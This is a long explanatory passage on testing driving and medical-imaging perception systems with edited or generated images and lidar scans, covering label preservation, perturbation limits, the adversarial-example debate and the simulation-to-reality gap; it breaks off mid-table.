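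Suppose an edit meant only to change the weather also moves a pedestrian 15 pixels to the left, and the reference box is 40 pixels wide. The old and new boxes overlap by 25 pixels and together span 55, so their IoU is 0.45. "Pedestrian present" is still true, but a detector that finds the pedestrian exactly now fails the test, while one that leaves its box in the old place passes.

Adding snow to a driving scene can leave every bounding box and lane in place but change what the car should do. Braking distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and about 49 metres on snow (μ = 0.2). If a tester adds snow to a recording in which the driver braked 20 metres before an obstacle, and keeps that braking point as the expected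 answer, a system can pass the test by braking too late. The same edited recording would still be a sound test of lane detection.

*How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) separates two ways an edit can go wrong. It may fail to make the requested change, so the system appears to handle a change that was not in its input. Or it may also change something else, such as the nose in a face photograph when the tester only wanted to close the eyes, and the stored answer may then be wrong.

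Testers can also update the answer instead of preserving it. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) proposed this for edits that add vehicles or people to recorded sensor data. Their method changes the stored interpretation of the scene together with the data, so adding a car to the picture also adds it to the list of objects.

### Letting everything else vary

A written requirement helps to decide what an edit may change. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements with a precondition about the scene and a postcondition about the system's output. One, based on Virginia's driving code, is that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. An edit may change the other vehicle's colour, which is irrelevant to the rule, but must keep its lane and distance within the rule's limits.

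The tool, SEFAR, starts from images on which the system meets the requirement. It then looks for an edited image x′ such that

precondition(x′) is true and postcondition(N(x′)) is false

where N is the system under test. Experts arrange the irrelevant features in trees. "Vehicle in front", for instance, branches into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue. A diffusion model edits one feature at a time, with instructions to leave the rest of the scene alone. A vision-language model then compares the images that caused failures with their originals and describes the differences, and the program groups similar descriptions. In the next round it explores the features that came up most often in more detail. In one case this turned up teal, a colour that the experts had not listed.

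The search checks the postcondition for every image but does not check that the precondition still holds. The researchers checked this afterwards, using trained classifiers for a simulated driving dataset and a campus rover, and a vision-language model for images of Mars. The precondition still held in 91.3% of the edited images from the simulated dataset, 95.5% of those from the rover and 99.7% of those of Mars, or 93.4% overall. The classifiers for the driving images were only 94.5% accurate on average, so they may have wrongly flagged some images and missed real failures in others.

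On average, 16.3% of the tests made a system fail. That average leaves out several combinations of requirement and feature in which the broadest edits caused no failures, so it probably overstates how often such edits cause failures. But painting the vehicle in front green made the driving system violate the rule about accelerating in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue.

The number of real failures depends on how many of the failed tests had also lost their precondition. If the two averages applied to the same 1,000 tests, 163 would fail and 66 would have lost their precondition. In the worst case, all 66 would be among the failures, and 40% of the reported failures would be false alarms. The worst-case share of false alarms is much smaller where failures are common. When SEFAR changed the whole background for a rule against steering left out of the leftmost lane, the system failed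 about 90% of the tests. The precondition held in roughly 90% of the tests, so at least 80% were real failures, if the classifiers were right.

The lowest figure, 71.4%, came from edits to tree density under a rule about green traffic lights. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the classifiers had been too strict, since the road and surrounding objects had not changed. But they also noted that the green light was not always clearly visible in the starting image. A system that can't detect the light can't be expected to accelerate, so an image that doesn't show it clearly is a poor test of this rule, even if the light is green in the depicted scene.

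A requirement can also be incomplete. Under the same rule, the car should accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is close ahead in its lane. If a background edit puts a pedestrian on the road, the precondition is still true, but accelerating would be wrong. Either the experts who write the rule have to foresee such cases, or someone has to check the images for them.

### A diagnosis in a small region

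Medical images have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a narrow strip of an X-ray may contain the whole diagnosis. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. In one collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier trained on this collection can score well by detecting the drain.

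Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (*RadEdit*, 2023) needed X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax to expose this shortcut. The real test set contained only 16, so they made more by editing the pneumothorax out of other images. Each edit had to change the correct diagnosis from positive to negative while keeping the drain. The drain isn't part of the diagnosis, but the test couldn't reveal the suspected fault without it. The features an edit must preserve therefore depend partly on the fault the tester is looking for.

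An existing editor that followed only a text prompt removed the chest drain along with the pneumothorax, because the diffusion model had learned that the two usually occur together. RadEdit adds two masks. Inside the "edit" mask, the model follows the prompt. Inside the "keep" mask, which covers the drain, the program restores the original content after every denoising step. Elsewhere, the model can adjust the image without following the prompt, which avoids visible seams. An automatic check then discards edits if the change in the image doesn't match the change in the text.

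| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the biased collection** | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| **Trained on other data, also to outline drains and pneumothoraces** | 93.7% | 81.7% |

Bad edits could explain some of these errors, because a classifier that still reported a pneumothorax would be right if traces of it remained. The second classifier helps limit this possibility. It reported a pneumothorax in 18.3% of the edited images, while the biased one did so in 82.1%. If every image the second classifier flagged did still show a pneumothorax, and it missed none, the biased classifier would still be wrong on about 64% of the set.

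The researchers also added diseases to healthy lungs to test programs that outline the lungs. They reused the original outline as the correct answer, so the edit must not move the lung's border. To check this, they used a segmentation program that works fairly well on diseased lungs. The overlap between its outline and the reference (the Dice score, where 100 is a perfect match) was 95.5 on the original images. After edits that added fluid to the lungs, it was 93.9 with RadEdit and 78.9 with the text-only editor. Since the program and the disease were the same, most of the difference between the two editors must come from the editing.

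This method doesn't work for some tests. An enlarged heart changes the visible outline of the lungs, so the old outline would be wrong even after a careful edit. Pérez-García and colleagues also acknowledge that masks can't completely rule out unwanted changes.

### A car without a shadow

A lidar scan is a set of measured points that must satisfy geometric conditions that don't apply to a photograph. In the simplest model, each laser beam stops at the first surface it hits and produces one point, with a position and an intensity (the strength of the reflected light). The scan therefore has no points in the region behind a solid object.

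Suppose a tester inserts a car 20 metres ahead of the sensor, with a wall 10 metres behind it. The rear of the car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and the lidar's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically. At 20 metres the beams are about 7 cm apart horizontally and 14 cm vertically, so roughly 280 of them hit the car. Before the insertion, those beams produced 280 points on the wall. If the program adds the car's points without removing the wall's, the scan contains 560 points from those 280 beams, as if the beams had also passed through the car to the wall.

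No real car could produce this scan with such a sensor. If the detector misses the car, the reason may be that it has usefully learned that solid objects hide what is behind them. The failure is then weak evidence of how the detector handles real cars. A pass is equally hard to interpret.

When a pedestrian is standing directly behind the car's new position, the program has to change the scan and the reference list together. If it leaves the pedestrian's points in the scan, the detector can find the pedestrian through the car, and the test counts this as correct. If it deletes the points but keeps the pedestrian in the list, the test counts a miss for someone the sensor could not have detected.

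The number of points on an object also falls with the square of its distance, because the gaps between beams widen both horizontally and vertically. The same car would receive about 1,100 points at 10 metres and 70 at 40 metres. If the tester copies a scanned car from 10 metres and pastes it at 20, the pasted car has four times as many points as it should.

*MultiTest* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that handles these conditions. It identifies the road surface, picks a position and heading there for the new car, and rejects positions that overlap with existing objects. It then simulates beams at the angles of the real sensor, removes the points that the new car would hide, drops a few of the car's own points at random and adds measurement noise. If the new car hides more than 90% of an existing object, the tool leaves that object out of the evaluation. This cut-off is a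 judgement about meaning because it determines which partly hidden objects the detector should still find. For example, a distant car with 70 points that is 85% hidden keeps only about ten, but it still counts.

In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) altered real scans under rules meant to keep them realistic. They produced over 50,000 tests for five lidar systems and describe the false positive rate as low. *SHIFT3D* (Chen, 2023) searches for object shapes that mislead a detector and inserts them with realistic shadows. Even with correct shadows, an altered shape may no longer be the kind of object its label names.

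### One car, two sensors

Many driving systems combine camera and lidar data, so an inserted car has to appear in the same place in both. Gao and colleagues measured this by drawing a box around the car's lidar points, projecting it onto the image and calculating its overlap with the car's box in the image, as intersection over union (IoU). They also measured the statistical distance between altered and real data, using one metric for images and another for point clouds. Lower distances mean the altered data is more realistic.

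| How the car was inserted | Image distance | Point cloud distance | Camera–lidar agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied from another recording, random position** | 106.1 | 148.2 | 0.31 |
| **Simulated, random position** | 91.3 | 111.1 | 0.83 |
| **Simulated, valid position (MultiTest)** | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.82 |
| **A camera tool and a lidar tool combined** | 65.6 | 133.6 | 0.01 |

The combination of two single-sensor tools produced the most realistic images, but its sensors almost never agreed. The camera might show a car in the left lane while the lidar places it in the right. A real car can't be in both positions, so a system that fuses the two sensors has no correct answer to give. A tester who wants to know how the system handles contradictory sensors would have to write a different expected answer, such as slowing down. The combination's advantage in image quality also came partly from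 inserting only one car per image. With a single car, MultiTest scored 62.5.

Agreement between sensors is not enough either. Simulated cars at random positions scored 0.83, and both sensors showed the same cars, although some of them were off the road or in the air.

Sixteen people with degrees in computing compared four of the methods on 20 scenes and significantly preferred MultiTest's images, point clouds and camera–lidar agreement. They only ranked the methods, so the study doesn't show how many of the scenes would pass as real.

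### Identity and motion across frames

A driving system estimates speed and direction by following objects from one frame to the next. Suppose a lidar records ten frames a second, and an editor places a parked car 20 cm too far forward in one frame and correctly in the next. Each frame may be acceptable on its own, but the car appears to move at 2 metres per second. If the editor placed it 20 cm too far forward in every frame, its apparent speed would still be zero. Testers therefore can't judge a sequence by checking its frames separately. An edit could also swap two pedestrians' clothes halfway through a clip, which would make their paths wrong even though every box is still correct.

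Detection errors can grow at later stages. In *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2025) found that small changes to a lidar scan shifted the detected obstacles by up to 2.3 metres. When they applied such shifts to the position histories that trajectory predictors use, the predicted paths moved by up to 9.77 metres. However, in an earlier version of the study, they report that the predictors withstood most of the perturbations.

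One way to keep a generated sequence consistent is to generate the world before the sensor data. *LidarDM* (Zyrianov, Che and colleagues, 2025) builds a three-dimensional scene with moving objects and then simulates what a lidar would record in it. The scene specifies where each car is at every moment, so positions and identities carry over from frame to frame and the labels come with the scene. However, a car generated with the wrong shape will keep that shape in every frame.

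Models that generate the points directly have to learn these regularities from data. *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (Ran, 2024) describes an earlier diffusion model that produced noisy roads and walls, and ambiguous cars. An ambiguous car is a poor test object because people can't say whether the detector should find it.

Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar output for its own sensors. According to The Decoder, engineers can control it by changing the car's own manoeuvre, by editing the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing a scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with several camera views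 and lidar.

Each kind of control needs its own check. If engineers specify where another car should be, they can use that position as the expected answer, but only if the model puts the car there. If they change their own car's manoeuvre, the other drivers must react plausibly. A dashcam video contains no lidar measurements, so the distances in a lidar scan generated from it are the model's estimates and can't be checked against the original recording. The distances in a generated scan of an elephant that no Waymo car has ever scanned are also estimates, with no real measurements to check them against.

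Waymo claims that its scenes stay realistic and consistent when the car leaves the recorded route, where reconstructions from recordings break down visually, but its announcement gave no measurements to support this. Suitable tests would include the measure that Gao and colleagues used for camera and lidar, the distance between requested and generated positions, and the number of objects that change identity during a clip.

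Such checks are most needed for rare events. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found that generative models commonly had trouble with situations underrepresented in their training data.

### What could replace "imperceptible"?

Researchers call a change to a photograph imperceptible if people can't see it. Lidar scans have no standard view, so what people notice on a screen depends on the zoom, the angle and the size of the dots. Yang, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* that earlier attacks usually changed point clouds digitally without considering how a lidar works. A point moved by a few centimetres may look harmless but lie where no beam could have produced it. Conversely, just painting a car black may remove half its points, which is an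 obvious change on the screen.

The sensor's own accuracy offers a better limit. Pham and colleagues cite three common lidars with range errors of up to 2, 5 and 10 cm, and used the smallest value as their budget:

new point = old point + δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 2 cm

The limit applies to each point's shift δ, measured across all three dimensions together. This limit has a clear physical meaning. If the sensor can misplace a point by 2 cm, a scan altered within that distance may show the same street, measured slightly differently. The cars' true positions have not changed, which is a reason to trust the old label. No pixel budget gives a comparable reason.

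They also simulated a colour change from white to black by removing 60% of each obstacle's points, a figure based on an earlier study of coloured objects. The table shows how much the number of detected obstacles changed.

| Detector | Uniform noise of up to 2 cm across the scan | 60% of each obstacle's points removed |
|---|---|---|
| **PointRCNN** | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| **PointPillar** | 9.6% | 20.8% |
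| **Apollo (Baidu's driving system)** | 6.5% | 20.1% |
| **Voxel RCNN (cars only)** | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| **TED (cars only)** | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Some of these changes are slight shifts in a detector's box rather than cars that vanished. On the unaltered scans, the detectors' boxes had an average IoU between 0.7 and 0.8, and a car needs 0.7 to count. A box that slips from 0.71 to 0.69 therefore counts as a lost obstacle, although the difference might barely affect the car's planning software. Still, some detectors are surprisingly sensitive to small changes. Removing about one point in 10,000 from the obstacles changed Apollo's count by 2.5%, because Apollo adds up confidence over all the points in a region and a single missing point can push the total below its threshold.

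Limiting how far each point can move does not make the whole pattern of errors likely. Pham and colleagues used scans of 100,000 to 120,000 points and moved the points at random or, in some tests, all in the same direction within an obstacle, as a calibration error might. An adversarial search would choose the direction of each point's shift to do the most damage. Each shift would be within the specification, but a real sensor might almost never produce that combination. To judge this, a tester needs to know how errors vary together as well as how large they can be, and could find out, for example, by comparing many scans of an unchanging scene from a stationary sensor.

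Removing points needs a different limit, because it can remove the evidence that an object is there. With the beam spacing from the earlier example, a pedestrian 60 metres away returns about ten points. Losing 60% of them leaves four, which could equally come from a post. The pedestrian is still there, but the scan no longer supports the label, so the tester should also set a minimum number of remaining points.

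The same reasoning applies to radar, which measures distance, direction and relative speed. A tester would need a separate limit for each quantity, since the normal range of error may differ between them. The limits would also have to allow reflections that make one vehicle appear twice, because these can occur while the sensor is working normally.

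## Should a safety test use invisible changes, visible ones or both?

An 8/255 pixel budget or a sensor's error range keeps perturbations small. Fog, frost and graffiti alter an image far more, and a driving system must handle them too. Testers disagree about which changes belong in a safety test, partly because they want to answer different questions and partly because a large change makes the inherited label harder to trust.

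### What an attacker needs

Security researchers usually take a correctly classified image and search for the small perturbation that does the most damage. They argue that an attacker could exploit such an error without anyone noticing. A small change also lets them copy the original's label to the altered image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this step label propagation. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped devise this kind of test as a toy problem that would be easy to score. He and his colleagues hoped its solutions would also work on harder problems, but by 2018 this had not happened.

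Gilmer and colleagues take attacks seriously but doubt that attackers need invisible changes. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make invisible changes and found no compelling case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to handle a missing sign anyway.

An attacker's goal determines what must be preserved. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, but viewers must still be able to follow the fight, so the altered video keeps the original's label. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a picture of a face has no original image to preserve. The correct answer is "not the owner" whatever the picture looks like, so the test doesn't need a label carried over from an original image.

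Robustness to small changes may give no protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts. Changing only the background preserves existing strokes but doesn't stop a search from drawing a new one, so someone still has to check the images.

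Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what this means for defences. The co-authors argued that a defence which increases errors on ordinary images makes a system less secure, because an attacker can submit unaltered images until one fails. He replied that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. He would weight accuracy on ordinary and attacked images by how often an attacker is present. In one comparison, a defended classifier beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which means the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy on attacked images for each point it lost on ordinary ones (0.929 / 0.071).

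### What happens without an attacker

Engineers who test ordinary function raise the objection that worst-case patterns hardly ever arise by accident. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments in which random perturbations affected models less than adversarial ones did. A successful adversarial search therefore proves that a failure exists within the perturbation limit, but not that rain or sensor noise will produce it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) add in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that nearly imperceptible changes cover only a small part of what a camera encounters in use.

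Other researchers value worst-case failures as warnings about the features a model relies on. Goodfellow defends work on small perturbations as basic research that examines the shortcomings of neural networks and may later help security. He and his co-authors also agree that errors found by a search are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible. But identifying the feature responsible for such a failure takes a more specific test, such as editing X-rays to remove the disease but keep the chest drain, as Pérez-García and colleagues did.

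### A limit set by human performance

Hu and colleagues propose that a vision system should tolerate any change that leaves people's performance unaffected. To apply this rule they need one scale for very different changes. The settings of an image editor won't do, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see while brightening a pale one hides it. They define the visual change between an original x and an altered image x′ as

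Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an automatic quality score that is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and above 1 when it is better. A second automatic measure determines whether the change is visible.

Their two requirements apply only up to limits, t_c and t_p, which come from experiments with people:

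- **Correctness preservation:** accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction preservation:** for altered images with Δv ≤ t_p, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered images.

The second requirement needs no correct labels, so a system that is consistently wrong can meet it.

About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers used eight transformations: frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter, and changes to brightness, contrast and colour channels (RGB). For each, they collected five answers for each of 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs and the same number for the originals. They then grouped the answers by the amount of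 visual change and set the limits where performance first fell by a statistically significant amount.

For frost, t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91. On the much smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, both were 0.61, so the limits don't transfer between datasets. For contrast on ImageNet, t_c was 0.77 but t_p was only 0.28. People's answers apparently became less consistent well before their accuracy fell, perhaps because new mistakes and corrected ones cancelled out.

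Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The largest loss was in a CIFAR-10 model called RLAT, whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated. With frost, RLAT scored 98.8% on an existing benchmark but 94.1% across the range people tolerated. The benchmark understated the loss because it uses five fixed strengths per transformation and contains mostly mild changes. The six ImageNet models lost at most about half a percentage point.

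One of the gaps the researchers highlight is less convincing. Under JPEG compression, RLAT's accuracy reportedly fell by 4.8 points while only 2.3% of its answers changed. Both figures use the same limit of 0.60. Accuracy can't fall by 4.8 points unless at least 4.8% of the answers change, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

### Is human performance the right standard?

The finding that no model passed is also weaker than it sounds, because the statistical rule treats people and models differently. A change counts as tolerable for people if the experiment finds no significant loss. A model passes only if

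loss in accuracy + 1.645 × standard deviation of the estimate ≤ 0

A model that lost no accuracy would meet this condition only about 5% of the time. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the published standard deviation with Gaussian noise is 0.0061. With that value, ResNet50 would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, which is impossible because it already scored 99.5% on clean images. The measured loss is therefore more informative than whether the model passes.

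Average human accuracy can also stay high when people no longer recognise some of the images. Suppose people classify 95% of the originals correctly, and frost forces them to guess on 2% of the images but doesn't affect the rest. Their accuracy falls to 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1%. With 1,000 answers, a statistical test at the usual 5% level would detect a loss only if accuracy fell to about 93.7% or below, so this amount of frost would count as tolerable. Yet the unrecognisable 2% could account for the whole half-point loss of the ImageNet models, in which case testers would be blaming a model for missing cars that people could not see either.

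A search for failures would make the problem worse because it may favour those images. Hu and colleagues chose the strength of each change at random, so their limits describe ordinary variation and can't guarantee that an image selected by a search still has the right label. Someone therefore has to look at the failures, even when the changes are within the limits.

The standard also depends on the task and the sensor. Recognising a car in a fifth of a second is different from judging how far away it is, and Hu and colleagues left object detection to later work. Their visual-change measure suits blur, noise and fading but not an edit that moves a pedestrian. It has no obvious counterpart for lidar or radar, because people don't see with either. A radar may detect a vehicle through fog that hides it from a driver, so a limit based on eyesight would not count it as a failure if the radar missed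 the vehicle.

The requirements don't apply to visual changes above the higher of the two limits. A camera system could miss every car at a visual change just above 0.91 and still satisfy both rules for frost. The cars would still be on the road, so a safe vehicle would have to detect them some other way or slow down. People also make fatal mistakes in good visibility, so matching human performance may not be enough there either. The requirements are more lenient still because participants saw the images only briefly, and a driver who looks for a full second may recognise a car that they missed.

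### Visible changes in a moving car

Current tools for driver-assistance systems rely more on judgement than on large experiments. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) presents a tool with 38 static perturbations, which alter each camera frame separately. These include noise, blur, fog, false colours and black rectangles. The tool can also overlay filmed rain or smoke, simulate drops sliding down the lens, or alter only the regions that most affect the network's output, such as lane markings.

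In offline mode, the tool perturbs stored images and compares the system's outputs with reference answers or with its outputs on the originals. In live simulation, it alters each frame before the driving system receives it. The system's steering determines what the camera records next, so a mistake can grow or the car can recover. Testers can increase a perturbation's strength until the car fails, or use a search to combine perturbations with different roads.

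In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used an earlier version and found that offline testing and simulation can give very different impressions. Offline, they measured the overlap (IoU) between a network's outlines of objects and the correct ones. In simulation, they measured how often a different network completed a drive.

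| Perturbation | Offline overlap | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| **Impulse noise** | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| **False colours** | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| **Snow** | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| **Shifted image** | – | 20% | 64% |

Impulse noise did the most damage offline but hardly affected the driving, while snow did the reverse in Udacity. The networks and tasks differ, so the table doesn't show how much an outlining error would affect the same car. The results also differ between the simulators, which is another reason not to treat any one of these numbers as a property of the perturbation.

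Shifting an image also changes the correct answer. Lambertenghi and colleagues left shifted images out of the offline test because the correct outlines would have had to move too. They kept them in the driving test, although a system that reads a shifted image accurately may steer towards the wrong place. A low completion rate is still useful because it shows that the car can't cope with a misaligned camera, but it doesn't show that the car failed to recognise the road.

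For the other perturbations, the tool's developers tried to keep the correct action visible. They excluded effects such as upside-down roads from the default set. Three assessors increased the strength of each static perturbation until a person could no longer confidently infer how to drive, and Leonhard and colleagues set the maximum just below that point. Whether a person can tell how to drive is more relevant to a driving test than "car or not car", but the limits depend on the judgement of three people. Each perturbation also has only one limit for all scenes, and a brightness setting that is harmless on a dark road may hide the markings on a pale one. For the moving overlays, strength is opacity, from 20% to 100%, so testers need to check that the road stays visible.

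Many of these perturbations look nothing like real weather, but they may still expose weaknesses that matter in it. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the driving network with perturbed images, its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in simulated fog and from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, which supports the view that failures on artificial images can be useful warnings. However, the retraining also used two new roads, and success in clear weather rose from 64% to 78%. The researchers did not compare this network with one retrained on the new roads alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra driving data.

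### An altered sign in glare and fog

Security tests and weather tests can also be combined. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour, and varied the weather and the position of the sun. They ran five object detectors on the camera images and required an average confidence of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, the distance it needed to stop on dry asphalt.

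| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Confidence finally high at |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered sign, clear weather** | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| **Altered sign, sun glare** | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| **Altered sign, dense fog and low sun** | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The detectors passed the threshold well before the stopping distance when the sign was unaltered and the weather was clear. Altering the sign was therefore enough to cause a failure, and the glare made no difference at 25.55 metres. The glare setting is puzzling because it places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which represents night elsewhere in the study.

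The fog result is harder to interpret. None of the three cases has an unaltered sign in the same fog, so they don't show how much the alteration contributed. Vassilev and colleagues also don't describe checking whether a person could read the sign from 25 metres. They take the expected label from the simulated world, where the sign is present. That is a sound basis for requiring the car to stop, but if the image no longer shows the sign, it is a poor basis for counting a missed sign as a detector error.

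A car that slowed to 27 km/h in fog could detect the sign as late as these detectors did and still stop. The researchers' formula for stopping distance, which adds the distance covered during the reaction time to the braking distance, gives about 11.4 metres at that speed, assuming a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt. The study kept the speed constant, so it tested perception without this precaution.

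### Which test answers which question

| Question | Suitable test | Basis for the expected label |
|---|---|---|
| **Could an attacker cause an error unnoticed?** | Worst-case search within a small budget | The change is too small to alter what people recognise |
| **Could an attacker cause one openly?** | Any change that this attacker could make | The attacker's aim preserves the content, or a person checks it |
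| **Does the system tolerate what people tolerate?** | Random changes within human limits | People's average performance did not measurably fall |
| **Can the car drive with degraded images?** | Visible changes in live simulation | The simulated road is unchanged and a person could still choose the right action |
| **Which combined conditions defeat detection?** | Altered objects in simulated weather | The object is present in the simulated scene |

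Even the first row needs a human check, because a perturbation budget that preserves the label when the search targets one classifier may change it when the search targets a more robust one. A safety test for a car needs both invisible and visible changes if attackers are a realistic threat. Otherwise, visible changes should take priority, and worst-case searches are mainly useful for finding weaknesses to investigate.

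Testers should report results for invisible and visible changes separately, because a combined failure rate would depend on how many tests of each kind they ran. Failure rates on visible changes don't directly measure the risk on the road either. Hu and colleagues sampled the strength of each change evenly, and they note that heavy snow matters less to cars in the tropics. Suppose a system fails 40% of the time in heavy frost, which makes up 0.1% of its driving, and 1% of the time in light rain, which makes up 20%. It then fails in frost during 0.04% of all its driving and in rain during 0.2%, although it fails the frost test far more often.

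## Do failures on generated data occur in the real world?

Weighting a system's failures by how often frost or rain occurs assumes that the system also fails in real frost and rain. A correct label doesn't guarantee this. A detector may miss a clearly visible pedestrian in a generated street scene only because the generator left a faint texture that no camera produces. Conversely, if the generator draws every pedestrian with a crisp outline, the detector may find them all but miss real people in glare or motion blur.

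Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe the same two errors in driving simulators in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They call a simulated failure that doesn't recur in reality a false alarm, and use "false confidence" for cases where the simulator doesn't expose a real failure. "Synthetic-only failure" and "real-only failure" are clearer names, since the expected label may be correct in both cases.

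How closely a simulation must match reality depends on what is being tested. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They found effects such as lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce.

### Fidelity where it matters for safety

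Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, propose a definition that ignores harmless differences. They start from a scene description, which might list a near car, a distant car and rain. A synthetic image made from this description has safety-aware fidelity if

S(f(synthetic image)) = S(f(real image)) for at least one real image with the same description

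Here f is the system under test, and S keeps only the parts of its output where an error could be dangerous. For automatic emergency braking, Cheng and colleagues treat the near car, but not the distant one, as relevant to safety. Suppose the system misses both cars in the real image.

| | Near car | Distant car | Same safety-relevant error as in the real image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real image** | missed | missed | – |
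| **Synthetic image A** | found | missed | No |
| **Synthetic image B** | missed | found | Yes |

Image A hides the dangerous error, while image B reproduces it and differs only on a car that doesn't matter yet.

A system may give different outputs for a photorealistic generated image and the real image it resembles. Similar pixels guarantee the same output only when the difference between the images is small enough that the system is known to be stable across it.

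The definition is lenient because it requires only one matching real image. If a detector misses the near car in one of 1,000 real images with the same description, a synthetic image is faithful whether the detector misses the car or finds it. A generator could therefore produce only faithful images and still give a very misleading failure rate. Cheng and colleagues leave the fidelity of whole distributions, and of sequences in which the car reacts, to later work.

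The study took 90 photographs from KITTI, a collection of recorded driving data, and made three synthetic versions of each. One imitated the look of a driving simulator, and the other two were redrawn by a diffusion model from the photograph's edges or its depth map. The study then ran three object detectors on every image, compared each synthetic version with its original photograph, and counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one of the two. In one photograph with six nearby cars, a detector missed two. In the synthetic version it found both but missed a car it had found in the photograph, so the result changed for three cars even though the number of misses differed by only one.

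To calibrate a generator, the researchers tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness for its images, using five values for each, and looked for the combination with the fewest disagreements. The table shows the number of disagreements for the best and worst combinations.

| Synthetic version | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator style** | 105–123 | 215–244 | 105–130 |
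| **Redrawn from edges** | 216–231 | 475–512 | 107–117 |
| **Redrawn from depth** | 230–240 | 592–610 | 240–256 |

The best setting had 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. The choice of generator usually mattered more, and even the lowest count was more than one disagreement per image. The best setting also depended on the detector, so a tester would have to recalibrate after changing detectors. With the simulator style, FCOS had the fewest disagreements at higher contrast and brightness, while SSD300 had the fewest at slightly lower values.

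These gains may not carry over to new scenes, because Cheng and colleagues chose the best setting and measured its benefit on the same 90 images. They also judged an object's relevance by its size in the image, which they call an oversimplified substitute for a safety analysis. For example, a child half hidden behind a parked car could appear small in the image but be very close.

Photographs are harder to pair with generated images when the generator works from text. The researchers had ChatGPT describe the photographs and DALL-E 3 generate new images from the descriptions, but they couldn't precisely control how many vehicles appeared or where. They had to compare how often the detector missed nearby objects overall, so they couldn't tell whether it made the same mistake on the same object.

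### The same tests on a simulated car and a physical one

A stronger test is to let the system drive both in a simulator and on a physical track. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a 1:16-scale electric car, an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three lane-keeping networks for the simulator and three for the physical car, and checked that each could drive 50 laps without leaving the road. While the car drove, software altered each camera frame with one of 19 common corruptions at one of five strengths, or with an adversarial pattern that pushed the steering to one side. The car drove one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track for each combination of network and alteration, 642 laps in all.

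Their counts give these shares of laps on which the car left the road, at least briefly.

| Alteration | Failed in the simulator | Failed on the physical track |
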